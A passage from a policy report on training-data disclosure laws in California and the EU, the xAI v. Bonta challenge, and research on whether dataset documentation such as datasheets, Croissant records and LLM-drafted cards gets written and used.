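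Unlike the EU, California provides no form and does not define "high-level". The law firm Goodwin (2026) reported that many developers seemed to be waiting to see what the largest companies published and would probably follow their example. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first disclosures from two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, as broad and general.

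Smaller companies have also taken this approach. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) has a separate heading for each topic. Under sources, it lists "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets", which could describe nearly any developer's data. Under purpose, Inflection AI says the data serves its mission to unite emotional intelligence and raw intelligence.

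### What OpenAI's two disclosures reveal

OpenAI has published disclosures under both laws. Its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs. Its EU disclosure, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is seven pages long and covers that model and later releases based on it.

| Question | California disclosure | EU summary |
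|---|---|---|
| Which public datasets did OpenAI use? | Names none | Names Common Crawl |
| Which websites did it crawl? | Does not say | Gives kinds of site, such as academic repositories and government resources |
| How much text did it use? | Trillions of tokens of text, images, audio and video together | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Did it license data? | Mentions data from partners | Ticks neither "yes" nor "no", but an added box marked "other" |
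| Did it train on users' data? | Yes, though users can opt out | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |
| Did it use synthetic data? | Yes | Yes, including output from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 |

A novelist who reads both documents learns that OpenAI's data "may be protected by copyright". The EU summary also names OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, and says it is designed to obey instructions in a website's robots.txt file, which lists what crawlers may copy. The novelist can therefore add an instruction to her own website's file asking GPTBot to stay away in future.

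A writer cannot find out whether GPT-6 Astra trained on her books. She could check whether Common Crawl copied her website, but OpenAI does not say which archives it used or which pages it kept. A page's presence in Common Crawl does not show that it reached the model, because developers may filter the archive heavily. C4's makers, for example, discarded most of the archive they used. OpenAI also gives no specifics about private datasets from third parties, which might include a collection of books.

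*OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that OpenAI's copyright counsel asked California lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data.

Someone worried about personal data learns only that the datasets may include some and that OpenAI tries to filter it out. Asking the company directly may not help. Researchers at two California universities requested their personal data from several companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. None of the replies addressed the request about training data, according to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*.

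OpenAI's answer on illegal content is also hard to use. OpenAI says its measures "may include" hash-matching, the method that found the abuse links in LAION-5B, so readers can't tell whether it ran that check on this model's data.

The dates are also hard to reconcile. In the California disclosure, OpenAI says it began collecting data in about 2018. In the EU summary, it dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded. The earlier date may refer to material that somebody else collected, but OpenAI does not explain it.

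### xAI's constitutional challenge

xAI, the developer of Grok, has asked the federal courts to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against it. xAI argues that the law is too vague, compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, and takes its trade secrets without compensation.

The speech argument depends on which test the court applies. Under strict scrutiny, California must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it, and few laws pass. The test for commercial speech, such as advertising or product information, is easier to meet. xAI wants strict scrutiny, and *X Corp. v. Bonta* gives it some support. That case concerned a law that required social media companies to report on their policies for six categories of content. According to Midpage's summary, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, treated those reports as non-commercial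 speech and applied strict scrutiny.

xAI argues that even a partial list of sources could reveal trade secrets by showing rivals which data to collect. It also argues that the term "high-level" is too vague for a company to know how much detail the state can demand.

California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, and that they help people compare systems and see where a system's biases might come from. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports the state's claim that this serves "an important governmental interest". The state's lawyers add that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI has not named a specific secret it would have to reveal.

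On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement against xAI during the case. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech and that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. According to PPC Land, he accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found that xAI had not described its secrets specifically enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field.

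The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so xAI must still comply. The appeal concerns only the injunction, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling for xAI could undermine other transparency laws.

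The trade-secret argument looks weak so far, because xAI has already published a California disclosure that names only broad groups of sources. The complaint about vagueness is stronger. If broad groups are enough to comply, xAI has to reveal very little, so the public learns very little. If they are not enough, companies cannot tell from the law or the first disclosures what they have to add.

Some free-speech advocates support California's law. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies control what the public knows about their systems, and that transparency laws help people make informed decisions. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) describes another supporting brief, from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and 28 scholars and civil society groups.

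### Contents or reasons?

Orr objects that a list of contents does not explain its makers' choices. He doubts that more detailed lists would make companies accountable, because people cannot challenge a choice without knowing the reason for it. For example, developers do not disclose how their crawlers select pages to copy, although research he cites shows that the selection can favour older, well-linked English-language sites. He also argues that documentation written afterwards turns improvised decisions into a tidy story. He compares the current disclosures to "transparency theater", a phrase he takes from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek.

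Supporters of the laws can accept most of this and still want the summaries. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology told Transformer that transparency is "the floor for AI governance, not the ceiling". The Commission likewise calls its form a "common minimal baseline".

Another argument for starting with contents is that stated reasons are easy to write and hard to check. OpenAI already gives a reason for its filtering in the GPT-6 Astra summary, repeatedly saying that it filtered data for "quality and safety". The makers of C4 could have said the same about their list of bad words, and readers would still not have known how much African American English it removed.

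Requiring reasons would also be legally riskier in the United States. AB 2013 already requires developers to say why they cleaned their data, but a short answer such as "to remove duplicates" is a plain fact about a product. A law that made developers explain which text they considered hateful, and why, would be much more like the requirement to report on content policies in *X Corp. v. Bonta*.

The First Amendment does not bind the EU, and the Commission can revise its form as it gains experience. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend more structured questions and a central website for all the summaries, which would at least make them easier to find. The form could also ask for the dates of each Common Crawl archive and the share of text that each filter removed. Together, these answers would let outsiders test some of the reasons a developer gives, without revealing how it mixed its sources.

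## Whether datasheets are written, read and acted on

The laws on training-data summaries apply to companies that develop certain kinds of AI model. They do not oblige a hospital, a university or a Kaggle user to describe a dataset, so most dataset documentation is still voluntary. Documentation can prevent a failure only if somebody writes it and somebody else reads it and acts on it. Researchers have measured fairly well whether it is written, but they have done little work on whether it is read and almost none on whether readers act on it.

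### How many datasets have a card

A dataset card is the short page that describes a dataset on Hugging Face. Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, counted 6,758 datasets there on 4 July 2022. Only 1,925 of them (28.5%) had a card with anything in it.

The team then read a random sample of 321 cards. About two thirds of the entries on a dataset's general description and structure had some content, compared with 17% of those on how the creators made it and 9% of those on its biases, limitations and other considerations for use. Only 12% of the cards identified the annotators. As a share of all datasets on the site, that is

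28.5% × 12% = 3.4%,

or about one in 30, though some datasets have no annotators to describe.

Hugging Face has since grown to more than 500,000 public datasets, and users created over 32,000 a month in 2025, according to *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026). Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues cite a later survey in which the most popular datasets generally had completed cards but the vast majority of all datasets did not.

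The newest count covers models instead of datasets. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, found 2,305,649 models on Hugging Face in December 2025, of which 33% had no documentation file, down from 60% in July 2022. The number of undocumented models still rose over that period, from about 33,000 to 754,000.

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the earlier count excluded empty cards and the later one included every file. The two most common words in the 2025 files were "information" and "needed". Hugging Face's template uses "More Information Needed" as a placeholder, so many uploaders probably left it in instead of answering.

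### Which questions go unanswered

Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024), in *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers*, studied data papers, which are articles written to describe a dataset. They used a language model to check 4,041 of them, published between 2015 and June 2023 in two journals, *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief*. At least 96% gave the recommended uses, the collection process and the sources. Other facts were much rarer, as a comparison with 232 papers from the datasets track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, shows:

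| What the paper reported | Data journals, 2015–2023 | NeurIPS datasets track, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on where the data applies | 8% | 65% |
| Social concerns, such as bias and privacy | 12% | 58% |
| Plans for corrections and updates | 0.4% | 54% |
| Dialect and setting, for language data | 18% | 72% |
| Who the people in the data are | 64% | 38% |
| Who collected the data | 4% | 3% |
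| Who labelled the data | 4% | 2% |

The percentages for the journals leave out papers to which a question does not apply. They also somewhat overstate how well the papers answer the questions, because a single vague sentence counted as an answer.

Journal authors describe the people in the data well, probably because medical researchers have long had to describe their patients. Authors in both groups rarely describe the people who collected and labelled the data, so readers can seldom tell whether anyone who labelled tweets in a dialect spoke it.

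More recent papers do better on some questions. Arda and colleagues checked 602 papers, mostly on heavily downloaded Hugging Face datasets, for 30 facts about the data. The average paper gave 19.2 of them, or 64%. More than 90% stated the dataset's uses and limitations, but fewer than a quarter said when the creators had collected the data, what was missing from it or how they had filled the gaps. Without dates, a hospital can't tell whether its practices have changed since the creators collected the records.

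The 90% figure for limitations does not show how much practice has improved since the NeurIPS papers of 2021 to 2023, because the samples of papers are different. In addition, a language model extracted the 30 facts, and people checked its answers for only 102 of the 602 papers.

### An experiment with 23 engineers

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a datasheet helps readers notice ethical problems. She recruited 23 people who worked with machine learning or were studying it. In the invented task she gave them, a chain of jewellery shops wanted software to detect faces in its shops, and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. The participants had about 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use a collection of face photographs for this.

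Boyd showed them 171 of the photographs, chosen so that 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. She randomly assigned 11 participants to receive a datasheet as well. It disclosed that the source of the pictures was heavily white and male, and that the people in them had not necessarily agreed to publication. Everyone thought aloud while working. Boyd then interviewed them, moving from general questions about their plans to a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

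| When the participant first raised an ethical problem | With a datasheet | Without a datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

In the datasheet group, 64% noticed a problem unprompted, against 33% of the others. With so few people, the difference could easily be luck. If the datasheet had no effect and the same 11 people would have raised a problem in either group, random assignment would still put seven or more of them in the datasheet group about 15% of the time. A trial with about 40 people in each group would usually detect a difference this large, and would cost about $3,200 in gift cards at the $40 Boyd paid each participant.

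Four of the seven first raised a problem while reading the datasheet, which is some further evidence that it helped. One of them highlighted the answer about consent and asked, "So the subjects didn't give permission?" The only person who never mentioned a problem had not read the datasheet at all.

All 12 people without a datasheet already knew that face recognition raises ethical questions, and all could name a problem by the end of the interview, though five did so only when Boyd asked. A question from a manager might have reminded these people just as well as a datasheet. But the datasheet also supplied facts that nobody could get from the pictures, such as the lack of consent.

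The experiment's conditions also favoured datasheets. Boyd gave some participants a candid, complete datasheet and little else to read, whereas most dataset cards on Hugging Face in 2022 did not cover bias or consent. She ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, and thought participants might have been thinking about race and policing more than usual. She also scored the recordings herself and could see who had a datasheet.

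### From noticing to acting

An engineer who notices a problem may still go ahead. Boyd asked participants to plan the system but not to build it. One participant with a datasheet considered the ethics of identifying thieves and judged the project "acceptable at a moral level". Others worried that the police would treat customers from some ethnic groups as suspects. Engineers who get the same facts from a datasheet may still reach different decisions.

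There is very little evidence that documentation leads to better models or less harm. Of the 59 publications that Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues reviewed, 51 proposed a documentation tool and eight studied such tools in practice. A few researchers had tested whether their tool made people reflect, but most offered little evidence that their tools achieved their aims, which usually included transparency and accountability.

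Bajcsy and Keyrouz looked for a link between documentation and use. They compared the number of times a model was downloaded with how far its model card's vocabulary overlapped with that of a draft standard for AI documentation. The rank correlation was weak (0.33) among 92 typical models and close to zero (−0.04) among the most popular models.

Even a strong correlation would prove little, because people may write better cards once a model becomes popular, and a harmful model can have many downloads. The word counts are also doubtful, because the paper lists "number" and "available" among words that appear in none of the nearly 1.6 million cards.

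A more direct test would be to give several teams the same data, give only half of the teams a datasheet, and then evaluate the finished models on people from somewhere else. Nobody seems to have done this, so the claim that datasheets prevent failures rests mainly on individual cases and on the plausible idea that people choose better when they know more.

### Why creators leave the hard questions blank

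This is partly because creators do not see what the datasheet questions are for. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues interviewed 14 people at one large technology company, including data scientists, software engineers and project managers. Between two interviews, each participant tried to answer every datasheet question about a dataset they had recently worked with.

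The participants thought documentation was useful, for instance to help colleagues find a dataset and start working with it. But they cared more about whether the company had approved a dataset for a purpose than about whether anyone should use it that way. They did not connect the documentation questions with the ethical problems behind them. Many also found it hard to imagine what someone unfamiliar with the data would need to know. When they could not answer a question, they usually did not ask for help.

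Two of the five researchers had helped write the datasheet questions, so they had no obvious reason to look for failure. The researchers stress that they were not evaluating datasheets, because participants received the questions in a Word document without the usual guidance on when to answer them. Even so, the interviews weaken a main argument for datasheets, that answering the questions makes creators think.

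Pushkarna and colleagues had a better experience at Google, where teams discovered problems in their data while writing data cards. The form's designers worked with those teams, and creators may reflect more when somebody is there to ask what an answer means.

Dataset creators also have little incentive to write datasheets, because the work takes time and mostly benefits other people who use the data later. Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 practitioners in India, Africa and the United States who worked on AI for high-stakes fields such as health. Ninety-two per cent had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with the data caused trouble later in the project. One cause was poor documentation passed between organisations. Another was that practitioners got more credit for building models than for looking after data.

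The documentation tools themselves are a further obstacle. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues identify four patterns in their design that may discourage people from using them:

- Designers disagree about how documentation is supposed to help. Some want creators to reflect, some want users to inspect a dataset quickly, and others want to repair poor records after release.
- Designers rarely involve the people who would use or rely on the tool. Thirty of the 51 proposals do not mention doing so. Ten describe consulting such people, and two of those describe building the advice into the tool.
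- Few designers discuss the work they are asking for. One form took between six and 24 hours to prepare. Questions about annotators' pay may require records that an engineer cannot see, and questions about offence or harm require judgements that few engineers have training in.
- Most designers leave it to others to fit the tool into an organisation's software and procedures.

Thirty-one of the 51 tools appeared between 2022 and 2024, and the reviewers want researchers to stop designing more until they understand why companies do not use the existing ones. This is sensible advice, although the review covers only published tools, and some companies may have internal forms that suit their staff better.

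### What requirements change

Authors answer more questions when a publisher asks them to. The NeurIPS datasets track encourages authors to attach documentation based on forms such as the datasheet, and Giner-Miguelez and colleagues found an attachment with 91% of the track's papers they examined. Plans for updates were covered in 54% of the NeurIPS papers, against 0.4% of the journal papers. The track's policy probably explains much of this and similar gaps, though researchers who choose a track for datasets may also care more about documentation to begin with.

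Limits on the data's use appeared in 12.4% of papers in *Scientific Data* and 0.7% of those in *Data in Brief*. *Scientific Data* recommends a section called "Usage Notes", which prompts authors to think of something to write there, and 61% of its papers that stated limits had relevant passages in that section.

General encouragement was not enough to get NeurIPS authors to describe the people who collected or labelled their data. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues therefore want publishers to ask for a profile of the participants at each stage, covering their number, demographics, qualifications and employment terms. Editors would still have to read the answers, because authors could otherwise submit uninformative ones.

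NeurIPS went further in 2026 by requiring every dataset submission to include a file about responsible AI in the Croissant format, according to Arda and colleagues. In a survey after the 2025 conference, 16% of authors reported difficulties with submission, mainly in hosting the data and generating the Croissant file. The survey took place after acceptance, so it may have missed people who had given up.

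### Croissant and the draft standard

Croissant sorts a dataset's description into fixed fields that software can read. The dataset-sharing sites Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML all support it. The version that Arda and colleagues used has ten basic fields, such as name, creator and licence, and 20 about responsible AI, such as how people labelled the data and what its limitations are. A conference can use software to find blank fields, and a search engine can let users filter datasets by licence.

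A hosting site can fill in some fields automatically, such as a table's column names, but it cannot work out from the file why the creators left some people out. Software also cannot check whether an answer is true. A Croissant record for the Kaggle stroke table could give its source as "Confidential Source" and pass an automatic check.

Fixed fields can also be ambiguous. When Arda and colleagues had people check the entry for a dataset's publisher, they agreed slightly less often than they would have by chance. Some thought the publisher was the site that hosted the data, while others thought it was the conference or the authors' employer. If experienced researchers disagree about that, they are unlikely to interpret "social impact" in the same way.

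A consortium led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on a common standard. In September 2025 it released a "zero draft", an early text with one template for datasets and another for models. It intends to submit the draft to the International Organization for Standardization. Bajcsy and Keyrouz, who work at NIST, compared the draft with a sample of Hugging Face model cards. They counted a card as a match if even one of its headings resembled one in the template. By one measure, 35% of typical cards matched the dataset template, compared with 56% of cards for the most popular models.

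Adopting the standard would therefore require many people to change their habits. Bajcsy and Keyrouz suggest also updating the templates regularly to reflect what people write in their cards. This would keep the standard current as the technology changes, but uploaders seldom write about ethics, so a template based on common practice could leave it out too. Bajcsy and Keyrouz want people to review each update, and the reviewers would need to keep the questions that uploaders prefer to skip.

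### Cards written by language models

Language models could do much of the writing. Arda and colleagues tested how well 24 systems could fill in all 30 Croissant fields from a dataset's paper. The best system, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the whole paper once, scored 0.71 out of 1. Systems that split the work into several steps scored lower with the same model, mostly because they missed facts in the paper.

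Newer models will probably do better, and the mistakes were usually not inventions. People who checked the entries of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found fault in 16.6% of their ratings. Most of those entries were incomplete or in the wrong field. Invented information accounted for 9.7% of the faults:

16.6% × 9.7% = 1.6% of ratings.

At 30 fields per record, that is roughly one invented entry in every two records. The dataset's creator could catch the error by reading the draft, but someone else relying on the record probably could not.

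The main limitation is that even a better model can only extract what a dataset's creators have written. The average paper leaves about 11 of the 30 fields undocumented. Some of the missing answers may be on a website or in the data itself, but only the creators can supply the rest.

*MetaGAI* reports similar results. Ten language models wrote cards from papers, and the cards for datasets were consistently worse than those for models. On average, the language models filled more than 70% of the expected entries in sections with plenty of explicit facts, but fewer than half in those on ethics and maintenance. AI papers often treat the dataset as secondary, so they contain little of the information a dataset card needs.

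Comparing several models' drafts does not solve this. When the researchers had three smaller models draft the same cards, the ethics sections were among the most alike, mainly because all three models had so little evidence to work from. The researchers want people to treat automatically generated cards as drafts and check them.

### Saving labour without losing the author's judgement

Arda and colleagues argue that people cannot write this documentation by hand at the rate at which new datasets appear. If each of the 32,000 datasets created on Hugging Face every month took six hours to document, the total would be

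32,000 × 6 = 192,000 hours,

which is a month's work for about 1,200 full-time staff. But no single organisation would have to do it. Each creator would spend about a day on their own dataset, and many uploads are small experiments that need only a few lines. For a serious dataset, the cost is slight. Sony spent more than $750,000 on FHIBE, its collection of consented photographs, so even a week of writing would have been a tiny part of the budget.

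Automation also moves some of the labour instead of removing it. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues point out that somebody has to check what the software produced, and that the choices built into it may be hard to see. A creator who approves a fluent generated paragraph about privacy may do less thinking than one who writes the answer unaided. But the interviews by Heger and colleagues suggest that many creators do not think much about ethics when writing unaided either, so the loss may be smaller than Gebru and colleagues feared when they opposed automation.

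A reasonable compromise is to have software do the counting and copying, and people answer the questions that require knowledge or judgement. Software can report the number of rows, duplicates and missing values, and the share of each group in the data. If it finds nothing about consent, it should leave the field blank and prompt the creator to say whether the people in the data agreed. A direct question may achieve more than a long form. In Boyd's experiment, seven people who had said nothing about ethics named a problem as soon as she asked.

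Creators might still click through such questions without thinking. Researchers could test this with a variation on Boyd's experiment in which half the creators answer questions about the gaps and the other half approve a finished draft. The researchers would then count the problems each group noticed.
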